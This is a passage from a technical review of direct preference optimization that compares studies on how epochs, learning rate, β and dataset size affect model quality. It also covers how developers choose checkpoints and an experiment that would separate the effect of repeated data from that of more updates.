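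In one study, performance did start to decline just as training began repeating data. *POET* (2025) used DPO to train language models that rewrite users' prompts for image generators. Each training round used 10,000 samples from a set of about 60,000, so six rounds made one pass. GPT-4o compared the resulting images. Every measure improved for six rounds. After that, image quality and aesthetics began to decline and the average win rate fell, although the match between text and image kept improving.

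The paper concludes that one pass is enough and that further passes may cause overfitting. The timing of the decline fits that reading, but the decline also began after six rounds of updates, and a seventh round on new samples might have had the same effect. The average also hides a trade-off, since someone who cared only about whether the image matched the text would have had reason to continue.

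Longer training can also hurt when the extra data come from the rest of the dataset. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained DPO and WPO, a weighted variant of DPO, on 100,000 samples. Training on the full dataset gave worse results, as measured by a synthetic "gold" reward that stands in for human judgment. The paper suggests overfitting to the training prompts as a possible cause but does not test this.

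### Five epochs without a decline

The clearest gains from additional epochs come from a much narrower task. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. In one comparison, the chatbot describes the Booking app, and an advertisement for Expedia appears either after the opening sentence or at the end. People compared pairs like this on six questions, such as which version reads more smoothly, and answered "A", "B" or "Tie".

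Ai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to predict those verdicts. The prompt contained the two versions, the human verdict was the chosen answer, and the other two verdicts were the rejected ones. They trained one model on 23,530 pairs for advertisements marked as sponsored and another on 21,381 pairs for unmarked advertisements, each for five epochs. The table gives the percentage of held-out verdicts that the models predicted correctly.

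| Epochs of DPO | Marked as sponsored | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 47.9 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| 3 | 50.2 | 55.8 |
| 4 | 50.8 | 55.4 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 55.8 |

The second epoch added almost 8 points for unmarked advertisements, or 40% of the total gain, and 1.6 points for marked ones. After the third epoch, accuracy stayed roughly level. The small movements could be noise, since Ai and colleagues give a margin of error of about 1.6 points for the starting and final models.

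Even the first epoch contained some repetition. Each condition had 9,288 human judgments (258 conversations × 6 pairs of positions × 6 questions), of which about 7,400 went into training. Ai and colleagues turned these into more than 20,000 pairs by swapping versions A and B and by pairing the right verdict with each of the wrong ones. Each judgment therefore appeared in about three pairs per epoch, or around 14 over the five epochs.

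Much of the improvement came from correcting a bias toward B. Before DPO, the model for unmarked advertisements was right in 67% of the cases where people had chosen B, but in only 12% of those where they had chosen A. After five epochs, it was right in 63% and 50% of these cases, and its accuracy on ties had risen from 22% to 53%. Pairs with the two versions swapped are well suited to removing such a bias, but one epoch was not enough to remove it completely.

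Accuracy depends only on which response the model ranks higher, so the margins may have grown far beyond what the human disagreement justified without changing any predictions. Zephyr's steady scores on chat tests show that such growth can be harmless on the measure that matters to the developer.

### What could explain the spread

Three of these studies report enough detail to compare their settings. In the table, "adapters" means low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them.

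| | Rafailov and colleagues | Barla and colleagues | Ai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs per epoch | 92,000 | about 61,000 | 21,381 (unmarked) |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 32 |
| Updates per epoch | about 720 | about 950 | about 670 |
| β | seven values | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| Weights trained | all | adapters | adapters |
| Measure | win rate | win rate | correct verdicts |
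| Best result | a quarter of an epoch, when loosely constrained | after a few epochs | level from the third epoch |

Dataset size explains some of the contrast. The Pythia models peaked after 23,000 pairs, which was a quarter of an epoch in that study but would have been slightly more than one epoch in the advertising study. Dataset size cannot explain the results on UltraFeedback, where one epoch contains more than twice that many pairs.

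β has better support, because Rafailov and colleagues varied it while holding the data and the model fixed. The gradient suggests why a small β brings the peak forward. At a gap of 20 between the two log-ratios, the weight σ(−*m*) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12 if β is 0.1, but only to 0.45 if β is 0.01. The gradient also contains a factor of β, which would slow training down at small values, but optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp largely cancel it by rescaling the gradient. With a small β, pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore keep pushing it away from the reference model at nearly full strength.

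Differences in β leave much of the variation in timing unexplained. The advertising study, the UltraFeedback runs and the half-epoch checks from 2023 mainly or exclusively used a β of 0.1, yet their best results came anywhere from half an epoch to several epochs into training.

The learning rate may matter as much as the number of epochs. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models in five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a grid of learning rates and β values. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win roughly 85% of direct comparisons. The worst settings made the model worse than it was after SFT. A run with such settings could easily be mistaken for one with too many epochs.

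The best learning rate also depended on the measure. The same 4-billion-parameter model scored best on chat benchmarks at a rate of 0.0000004, but scored best on fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following at a rate five times as high. Settings that worked well on Dolci, the preference data released with Olmo 3, did not reliably work well on UltraFeedback. If the best learning rate changes with the dataset, the best number of epochs at a given rate probably does too.

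The summarization and Qwen3 studies do not establish a simple rule that larger models tolerate more epochs. In the summarization study, larger models degraded less at a fixed learning rate. In the Qwen3 study, the best learning rate rose as model size increased from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, then fell as size increased to 14 billion. These findings are compatible because they concern different model families and different questions.

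Training only adapters could delay the decline, because it limits how the model can change. In the UltraFeedback runs, the adapters amounted to only 0.5% to 1.5% of the model's parameters. In both studies that used adapters, the models improved beyond the first epoch, whereas the Pythia models, which had all their weights trained, peaked early. But the studies also differ in their models, data, tasks and learning rates, and the same learning rate affects adapters and full weights differently. Only runs that are otherwise identical could show whether adapters delay the decline. Adapters do not prevent overoptimization, as the eventual drop on UltraFeedback shows.

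The main reason to treat the advertising result with caution is probably the small number of possible outputs. Unlike a summary or a chat answer, a verdict can take only three valid forms, and the training pairs compare all three. The model therefore has little room to drift toward an answer that nobody has judged, which removes one of the main causes of overoptimization.

The test was narrow as well, since the held-out verdicts concerned the same six questions as the training data. Ai and colleagues wanted a model that predicts verdicts, and for that purpose two or three epochs were clearly better than one. The UltraFeedback runs are the closer precedent for a model that writes free text. They also improved after the first epoch, but then lost much of what they had gained.

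## Do training loss and accuracy show when quality declines?

Neither the DPO loss nor preference accuracy reliably shows when a model's answers start to get worse. Both can improve while quality falls, and the loss on held-out pairs can rise while quality is still improving. Developers often rely on these easily computed numbers anyway. The best-known warning against reading too much into them comes from Zephyr, a model whose training continued long after it had fitted its training pairs.

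### Zephyr's three epochs

Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on about 200,000 filtered UltraChat dialogues with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with a β of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. To find the best amount of training, they combined one to three epochs of SFT with one to three epochs of DPO. They scored the resulting models on MT-Bench, a 160-question chat test graded by GPT-4.

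One epoch of DPO was enough to fit the training pairs almost perfectly, but the best model in the grid was trained with one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO. This recipe produced the final Zephyr-7B. When SFT lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse. The reason is unclear, partly because extra SFT changes both the model that DPO starts from and the reference model.

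The scores in the grid range only from about 7.0 to 7.3, so some of the differences may be noise. Tunstall and colleagues give no margin of error for MT-Bench, but it can be estimated roughly. Suppose that GPT-4's grades for one model have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that half of the variance comes from some questions being harder for every model. Each model's average would then have a random error of about 0.11 points. Among nine equally good models, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.33 points between the best and the worst, slightly more than the spread in the grid. On these assumptions, the grid cannot establish that three epochs beat two, or that longer DPO hurt the models with more SFT.

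AlpacaEval provides better evidence. It uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model, and Tunstall and colleagues report standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points.

| Training | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| The same, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

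The model trained with DPO for three epochs scores 4.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than the one-epoch model. This gap is almost three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The first epoch produced about half of the total gain on MT-Bench but almost none of the gain on AlpacaEval.

However, the three-epoch run differed from the one-epoch run even during the first pass, so its final model is not simply the one-epoch model trained for two more passes. In each run, the learning rate rose during the first tenth of its training and then fell steadily to zero. When the three-epoch run finished its first pass, its learning rate was still about 74% of the peak, whereas the one-epoch run's had reached zero.

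Zephyr is good evidence that a model can reach almost perfect training accuracy without its answers getting worse. Tunstall and colleagues stopped at three epochs, so their results provide little evidence of how long a developer can safely keep training.

### Comparing checkpoints

In the 2024 summarization study, Rafailov and colleagues tested this more systematically by plotting the win rates of their Pythia models against preference accuracy and against loss. With DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. With IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both ranked the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, higher accuracy did not go with a higher win rate. The results for loss were similar, whereas in pretraining and SFT a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

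The paper is inconsistent about whether these measurements came from training pairs or held-out ones. A caption describes them as training statistics, but an appendix states that all evaluations, including loss and accuracy, used 256 held-out prompts. If the appendix is right, the result is also evidence against relying on held-out loss and accuracy to show when quality declines.

The lack of correlation doesn't prove that loss and accuracy are uninformative. With 256 pairs, accuracy is about as noisy as the win rates, which could hide a weak relationship. The comparison of losses also mixes runs with different values of β. A gap of 20 between the two log-ratios gives a loss of 0.13 at β = 0.1 but 0.60 at β = 0.01, so two equally good models can have very different losses. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, because changing β never changes the sign of a margin. Loss might still track quality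 within a single run.

### Why a lower loss can mean worse answers

The loss depends only on the two answers in each pair, while quality depends on what the model itself writes. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer a probability of 0.50, a mediocre one 0.49 and a terrible one 0.01, and the preference pair contains only the first two. The table shows two models that DPO could produce.

| | Good | Mediocre | Terrible | Loss at β = 0.1 |
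|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| First trained model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Second trained model | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Both trained models make the good answer ten times as likely as the mediocre one, so they have the same loss and both rank the pair correctly. But the second model gives the terrible answer two thirds of the time.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) describes this as a failure of "win rate-correspondence", the property that any improvement in a training objective also improves the win rate. The paper gives two reasons why DPO lacks this property. The first, shown in the example, is that the pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the loss does not account for what the model now tends to write. Drawing the pairs from the initial model does not solve this, because the model's answers change during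 training.

The second reason would still apply if developers drew new pairs from the model throughout training. DPO trains a model to predict labels accurately, which is different from writing answers that people prefer. Zhang and Ranganath also show that the DPO loss can fall without improving either the win rate or the distance from the reference model. This does not contradict the derivation of DPO, which concerns only the exact minimum of the loss.

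Their experiments with other training methods support this explanation. They trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on objectives that, like RLHF, score answers sampled from the model during training. Across 72 combinations of dataset, objective and settings, a better training loss correlated with a higher win rate on test prompts (p < 0.0001), even though the losses were on different scales. Training loss thus seems more informative when it depends on answers the model generates.

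Rafailov and colleagues suggest another mechanism. They treat the model's score for each possible next token as an estimate of the reward still to come. The estimated value of a partly written answer then depends on the scores of all possible next tokens, including ones that never followed that text in the data. When β is small, this value is close to the highest of those scores, so a single overestimated token can have a large effect. The model can then fit the preference pairs well but write poor answers. This mechanism is consistent with the worse results at small β, but the summarization experiments did not test it directly.

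### Two kinds of accuracy

Another weakness of preference accuracy is that it measures change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −60, and DPO moves them to −78 and −65. The margin is positive, so the pair counts as correct. Yet the trained model is still about 440,000 times more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one.

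Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied ranking accuracy, the share of pairs on which the trained model itself gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. A DPO-trained Zephyr model scored 42% on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a different collection of preferences. Length explains some of this, because longer answers have lower probabilities and people often choose the longer answer. Adjusting for length raised the score to only 54%.

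Perfect training would not always correct the ranking either. Chen and colleagues show that if a share *p* of people prefer the chosen answer, ideal DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>1/β</sup>. With 80% support and β = 0.1, that factor is about a million. In the example above, the rejected answer would still be about 460 times as likely as the chosen one.

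Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate moved together while the model was close to the reference model, but became anti-correlated once it had moved too far away. This is the most useful finding for choosing a stopping point. A similar reversal might explain why the summarization study found no overall correlation with preference accuracy. If accuracy keeps rising while the win rate rises and then falls, the early positive correlation and the later negative one can cancel out. Accuracy would then be a reasonable guide early in training and a misleading one later, and accuracy alone would not show when the change happened.

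### Held-out loss as a stopping rule

In most machine learning, a rising loss on held-out data is the standard sign of overfitting. The most direct test of this for DPO is Barla and colleagues' UltraFeedback comparison, where higher held-out losses went with better win rates.

Overconfidence could produce this pattern. Suppose an early checkpoint ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly, and every margin, right or wrong, has a size of 1. Its average loss is 0.56. A later checkpoint ranks 80% correctly, but its margins have a size of 4. Its average loss is 0.82, higher than before training, because the loss on each wrongly ranked pair has risen from 1.3 to 4.0. The later checkpoint ranks pairs better and may well write better answers, but a developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss would discard it.

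Barla and colleagues did not test whether overconfidence was the cause, and the size of the mismatch may differ in other setups. But their comparison avoids the main weakness of the summarization study, because each curve follows a single run at a fixed β.

The mismatch between losses and goals also occurs outside DPO. *Don't stop me now* (2026) examines it in ordinary classification by comparing checkpoints selected with three different losses against checkpoints selected with the target measure, such as accuracy. DPO has a further problem because even perfect accuracy on held-out pairs wouldn't show how good the model's own answers are.

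The table summarizes what each measure can detect.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Whether the model is fitting its pairs | Any harm outside those pairs |
| Held-out loss | Overconfident margins on new pairs | Better or worse writing |
| Held-out preference accuracy | Whether the learned ranking carries over to new pairs | Overconfidence, and answers outside the pairs |
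| Win rate on new prompts | Changes in what the model writes | Flaws that the judge overlooks, and small changes |

Held-out accuracy is still the right measure for some questions, such as whether bad labels harm the learned ranking. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) tests this by flipping labels and mismatching answers in 20% or 40% of the UltraFeedback training pairs, then tracking accuracy on clean test pairs throughout training. This accuracy doesn't show whether bad labels also make the model's own answers worse.

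### Why did Zephyr improve when the summarization models got worse?

The Zephyr and summarization studies agree that accuracy is a poor guide to quality, so the apparent conflict is only about when quality falls.

The amount of training does not explain the difference between the two studies. Both used the same peak learning rate, but the Pythia models peaked after about 180 updates, while Zephyr trained for about 6,000 over three epochs. If the number of updates alone determined when quality declines, Zephyr should have declined long before the end of its first epoch.

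Differences in β and in model strength are more plausible explanations. Tunstall and colleagues used only β = 0.1 and started from a stronger model than any of the Pythia models. In the summarization study, the decline came earlier with smaller values of β and with smaller models. Zhang and Ranganath's DPO runs also support the explanation based on β. Their models reached about the win rate that theory predicted when regularization was stronger, but fell short of it when regularization was weaker.

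Some of Zephyr's gain may also come from using GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 both labelled the UltraFeedback pairs and graded the answers, so fitting the labels more closely might raise the grades without a general improvement. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours models trained on its outputs and also favours long answers that may be wrong. In the summarization study, by contrast, people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results.

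The UltraFeedback runs by Barla and colleagues are a partial check on this. They used the same preference data and β as Zephyr, and two of their starting models were SFT models from Zephyr's developers. The win rate still rose for the first few epochs with a Llama model as the judge, so the improvement beyond one epoch does not depend on using GPT-4 as the judge. However, both judges could be biased toward long answers.

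The later drop in those runs also suggests the simplest explanation, that Zephyr's developers stopped training before quality declined. Zephyr therefore looks less like an exception, although the comparison is not exact because Barla and colleagues trained adapters at a learning rate 20 times as high.

### How developers choose a checkpoint

Many developers fix the number of epochs in advance, often at one. Zhang and Ranganath argue that the weak link between loss and win rate helps explain why stopping this early can work, even without signs of overfitting. But one epoch would have been too little training for Zephyr and for the models that predicted people's preferences about advertisements, and about four times too much for the loosely constrained summarization models.

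Another common rule is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. Together AI, which sells computing power and training services, offers this as an automatic option for DPO. In an example from its *Early stopping* guide, a customer orders five epochs, or 120 updates. The loss is lowest after update 48, at the end of the second epoch, and doesn't improve at the next two evaluations. The service stops the job at update 72, keeps the model from update 48 and refunds the rest of the job.

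Stopping after two poor evaluations saves money, but if the loss rises before quality peaks, training ends before the model reaches its best quality. The result is also sensitive to noise, especially when the validation set is small. Saving every checkpoint from a full run costs more but lets the developer compare them afterwards.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss can also affect research findings. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) compared DPO with a method that turns 20 preference pairs into written instructions for the model. For DPO, they trained Qwen 2.5 32B on about 1,000 pairs for up to three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. The written instructions performed better on all seven datasets, though the difference on one was within the range of chance. If the selection rule led to a weaker DPO checkpoint,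 as it did on UltraFeedback, it may explain some of that lead. Krishnan and colleagues also note that they did not tune DPO's settings.

Held-out accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so choosing a checkpoint by it avoids the penalty for overconfidence but doesn't reveal the overconfidence to the developer. The larger risk is that accuracy stays level or rises after the model has begun to put more probability on poor answers outside the preference pairs.

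The most direct way to choose a checkpoint is to have each one answer new prompts and keep the one with the highest win rate. This seems practical at least once per epoch, although Barla and colleagues reject it on the grounds that developers cannot monitor win rates during training. In their own experiments, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 3.6 hours per epoch, while generating and judging answers to 805 prompts took about half an hour, even with their slower ensemble method.

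Win rates are noisy. A result near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If a developer tests five equally good checkpoints and the errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 2 points better than it is. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on different prompts removes this bias. Zephyr's developers chose their number of epochs partly by MT-Bench score, so the MT-Bench score they reported, 7.34, is probably slightly too high.

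The judge may also be unsuited to the task. When Krishnan and colleagues checked two candidate judges against known preferences, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the right answer in half of 20 pairs of mathematical solutions, no better than guessing. It was right on 80% of 20 pairs that tested factual honesty. A developer who uses a single judge to choose among many checkpoints will also tend to select for that judge's biases.

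Quicker measurements can help decide which checkpoints to test fully. For each DPO job, Together AI reports preference accuracy, the KL divergence from the reference model, and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. If KL divergence rises sharply while accuracy barely changes, the model is moving away from the reference model without getting better at ranking the pairs. That is a good reason to read some of its answers, but no fixed KL value marks the point where quality starts to fall. In the summarization study, that point depended on the model's size and the choice of loss.

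## Is the harm caused by repetition or by the number of updates?

Extra updates can make a model worse even if no pair repeats. Whether repetition adds to the damage is still unknown, because a second epoch both repeats every pair and doubles the number of updates. For example, when DPO's win rate dropped in the UltraFeedback runs by Barla and colleagues, the model had been trained on each pair several times and updated thousands of times.

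The two causes have different remedies. If repetition causes the harm, the developer needs more preference pairs. If too many updates cause it, new pairs would not stop the decline, but lowering the learning rate or stopping earlier would.

### An experiment that would separate them

One could randomly split 128,000 unique pairs, each with a different prompt, into two halves, then train one model on the first half for two epochs and another on both halves for one epoch. With a batch size of 32, each run makes 4,000 updates. Both runs need the same starting model, β and learning-rate schedule.

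The runs can share their first 2,000 updates. A researcher would train one model on the first half of the pairs, save it with its optimizer state, and continue training from that point twice, once on the same pairs and once on the new ones. Any difference between the two final models must come from the second stage of training.

A third run, with one epoch on the first half and its own complete schedule, shows what a developer gets by stopping after a single pass. Call the quality of this model *Q*<sub>1</sub>, that of the model with repeated pairs *Q*<sub>R</sub>, and that of the model with fresh pairs *Q*<sub>F</sub>. The effect of the second epoch then splits into two parts:

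$$Q_R - Q_1 = (Q_F - Q_1) + (Q_R - Q_F)$$

The first bracket is the effect of training for twice as long on fresh pairs. The second is the effect of repeating pairs instead of using fresh ones. Suppose the win rate is 60% after one pass, 57% after a second pass over the same pairs, and 58% after training for equally long on fresh pairs. Of the three points lost in the second epoch, two are due to the longer training and one is due to repetition.

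Even with this design, a *Q*<sub>R</sub> below *Q*<sub>F</sub> has two possible explanations. Repetition may do harm, or the model may just learn less from repeated pairs than from fresh ones, which add new judgments. If *Q*<sub>R</sub> is still above *Q*<sub>1</sub>, the second epoch was worth running in either case.

The experiment would need many test prompts, because the effect could be small. If a judge compares the two final models directly on 2,500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of one percentage point. The researcher would also have to try several random splits and several learning rates, since repetition might be harmless at a low rate and harmful at a high one.

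### What the nearest studies show

No published DPO study appears to have run this experiment. The closest attempt to control for the amount of training is in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which proposes a DPO variant whose training set is twice the size of the original preference dataset. One epoch of the variant therefore takes twice as many updates as one of ordinary DPO. The researchers also trained their DPO baselines on UltraFeedback for two epochs to check that the longer training did not explain the variant's better results.

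The second epoch made ordinary DPO worse. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on test pairs fell from 71.2% to 68.4%, and the score on RewardBench, a test of how well a model ranks answers, fell from 75.5 to 73.3. Among baselines that add a margin to the DPO loss, some win rates rose and others fell. These results support the paper's claim that longer training alone does not produce the variant's gains. They don't show why ordinary DPO declined, because no baseline was trained for the same number of updates on fresh pairs.

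*Maximizing Prefix-Confidence at Test-Time Efficiently Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) holds the number of updates fixed, but it uses a training method other than direct preference optimization. For each mathematics problem, the model trains briefly on the openings of its own sampled solutions. The researchers allowed 32 updates and varied how many samples the model saw and how often it saw them. Using 32 samples once each gave the best results on both problem sets tested.

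That result favors fresh data at equal training length, but it is weak evidence about DPO. The samples have no preference labels, and 32 updates are a tiny fraction of a DPO run. With so few samples, repetition also reduces variety much more than it would in a dataset of 64,000 pairs.

Other designs fix the number of unique pairs and let the amount of training vary. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026), which trains models by reinforcement learning on preference pairs, replays some earlier pairs in each batch. Every run uses all 39,369 pairs once as fresh data. Training takes 154 steps without replay and up to 192 with a replay share of 20%, or about 25% more. The paper warns that such comparisons can differ in total exposures and computation. The extra steps could therefore explain any benefit or harm from replay.

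### Tülu 3's epochs and learning rates

While developing Tülu 3, a family of open models released in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI tested several preference-training methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early version of the model. The best results came from length-normalized DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer before multiplying by β.

Because of that division, β values for the two versions of DPO are on different scales. Tülu 3's β of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.05 for two answers of 100 tokens, and to 0.005 for two answers of 1,000 tokens. Both are less strict than the usual 0.1, although 5 is 50 times as large.

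The table shows the runs with β = 5 and a batch size of 32. Each score is an average over benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, chat and safety.

| Epochs | Peak learning rate | Epochs × rate (in units of 10⁻⁷) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | – | 0 | 55.7 |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 57.3 |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 53.4 |

The two three-epoch runs used the same pairs and made the same number of updates, but one finished slightly above the starting model and the other 2.3 points below it. The damage therefore depended on how large the updates were, and neither three passes nor some 6,000 updates were harmful in themselves.

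Multiplying epochs by learning rate gives a rough measure of total training. With an optimizer such as Adam, the size of each weight update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the product indicates how far the weights could move over the whole run. Scores rise as the product increases from 0 to 5 and are lower at 15, which is consistent with a single peak. That peak could be anywhere between 3 and 15.

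But three runs and a starting point can't establish such a curve. The one-epoch run beat both three-epoch runs, so the scores are also compatible with harm from repetition that grows with the learning rate. A single-epoch run at 15 × 10⁻⁷ would have helped a great deal, because it has the same product of learning rate and epochs as the worst run but repeats no data. A score near 53 would have suggested that total training caused the harm, and a much higher score would have suggested that repetition did. Even then, tripling the learning rate can destabilize training in ways that tripling the number of updates does not.

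The developers give only one score for each setting, so the smaller differences may be noise. Their SFT runs give a rough idea of how large that noise is. When only the random seed changed, the average score ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 70.0 to 72.6 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The 3.9-point gap between one and three epochs at the higher rate is larger than both ranges, but the 0.4-point gain from three epochs at the lower rate could be noise.

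β changed the outcome even more than the learning rate did. With three epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁷, the score was 46.8 at β = 2, 53.4 at β = 5, 55.2 at β = 10 and 55.7 at β = 15. The number of passes, the number of updates and the learning rate were the same in all four runs, yet the results span almost nine points. At β = 15, the model had exactly the same average after three epochs as before training. A larger β makes the weight of a pair shrink after a smaller change in the model's probabilities, so the later passes do less.

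Ordinary DPO scored 55.2 in the same tests, half a point below the starting model. That run used three epochs, batches of 32, a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same settings that had worked well for Zephyr on the same dataset. The two results are compatible because Zephyr's gains were on chat tests, and chat is a small part of Tülu 3's average. Still, they show that the number of epochs that works well in one project is a poor guide to what will work in the next.

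Tülu 3's developers chose one epoch for the final models. The 8-billion-parameter version trained on 271,409 pairs in batches of 128, or about 2,120 updates. Their best UltraFeedback run had made about 2,000 updates at the same peak learning rate. The number of updates hardly changed because the final run used roughly four times as many pairs in batches four times as large.

The results for the 70-billion-parameter model are another hint that total training matters. On an early mix of data, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best average of four rates, 72.7, compared with 71.2 at 2 × 10⁻⁷. On the best mix, the lower rate did better, averaging 74.4 compared with 71.1. The best mix was probably several times larger, so one pass over it would take more updates, and a high rate would be more likely to train the model too far. But the two mixes also contained different kinds of data, which may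 explain the reversal just as well.

### Olmo 3's decline on new pairs

The clearest evidence that performance can decline without repetition comes from Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's next family of models, released in 2025. Its developers followed Tülu 3 in training with length-normalized DPO for one epoch, and they varied the learning rate and dataset size. In a one-epoch run, a larger dataset means more updates on pairs the model has not seen before.

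More pairs helped only up to a point, which depended on the task. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until the dataset reached about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, or roughly 590 to 780 updates in batches of 128, then levelled off or fell. Scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, were still rising when the other two began to drop.

Repeated pairs cannot have caused these declines or the ones in the 2024 summarization runs, where quality peaked within the first epoch. The Olmo 3 developers responded by treating dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate, and picking the combination that did best on their development tests.

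However, new pairs can still train the model on the same distinction. The pairs in this experiment came from delta learning, in which a large model writes every chosen answer and a small one writes every rejected answer, so no judge is needed. Here the two models were Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Any consistent difference between their answers recurs throughout the dataset, whatever the prompt.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strongly such a habit predicts the label. If the writer of the chosen answers shows some feature with probability *p*<sub>c</sub> and the writer of the rejected answers shows it with probability *p*<sub>r</sub>, a rule that looks only at this feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy

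$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the large model uses bold type in 70% of its answers and the small one in 30%, the rule is right 70% of the time. More pairs from the same two models don't change that figure. A model in training can therefore keep widening its margins by learning to imitate a style.

Curci and colleagues gave every run 1,000 updates in batches of 128, so the amount of training was equal. Training a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on pairs from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Pairs from just two models lowered it by 0.1 points on average, even though such pairs gave much higher preference accuracy during training across the models they tested. They did not remove the stylistic cues directly, so the evidence linking these cues to the poor results is indirect.

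This mechanism might contribute to the decline in the Olmo 3 experiment, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The developers saw similar trends in early tests with pairs labelled by a GPT judge. Delta-learning pairs also worked well overall, raising the average of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 51.9 to 57.6.

A single DPO stage can also improve performance on one task while reducing it on another. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that went through DPO after reinforcement learning. In the larger model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4 but lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 75.2 to 66.7. Both scores rose in the smaller model. Without scores from partway through the stage, it is unclear whether the larger model trained past its best point for reasoning or whether the data harmed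 its reasoning from the start.

### Why one epoch means different things

An epoch is a count of preference pairs, so the amount of training it contains depends on the other settings. The table compares six training recipes, all of which raise the learning rate during the first tenth of the run and then lower it steadily. The last column shows the peak learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, scaled so that the smallest value is 1.

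| Model | Unique pairs | Batch size | Epochs | Updates | Peak rate | Relative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 150,000 | 128 | 1 | 1,170 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 200,000 | 128 | 1 | 1,560 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 334,302 | 128 | 1 | 2,610 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 271,409 | 128 | 1 | 2,120 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 260,000 | 128 | 1 | 2,030 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 22 |
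| Zephyr 7B | 64,000 | 32 | 3 | 6,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 |

The totals for the five one-epoch recipes differ by a factor of more than 20, while Zephyr's total over three epochs is only about one and a half times Olmo 3 Instruct's over one. The comparison is rough, because Zephyr used ordinary DPO and the models and data differ. The total also measures the length of the path that the weights could follow, and that path can double back. Repetition might matter here because the same pairs may push the weights in more similar directions from one pass to the next than new pairs would, and so move the model further in directions specific to its dataset for the same total.

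Batch size has the most direct effect on the number of updates per epoch. With batches of 128, training on Zephyr's dataset would take four epochs to make as many updates as one epoch with batches of 32. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, but with Adam they don't make each update four times as large, so the model changes less per epoch unless the developer raises the learning rate.

A small dataset, like a large batch, means fewer updates per epoch. Ai and colleagues trained for five epochs to predict people's views on advertisements, which took about 3,340 updates for unmarked advertisements, fewer than Zephyr needed for two epochs. Their gains in the second and third epochs are therefore less surprising than they seem from the number of epochs alone.

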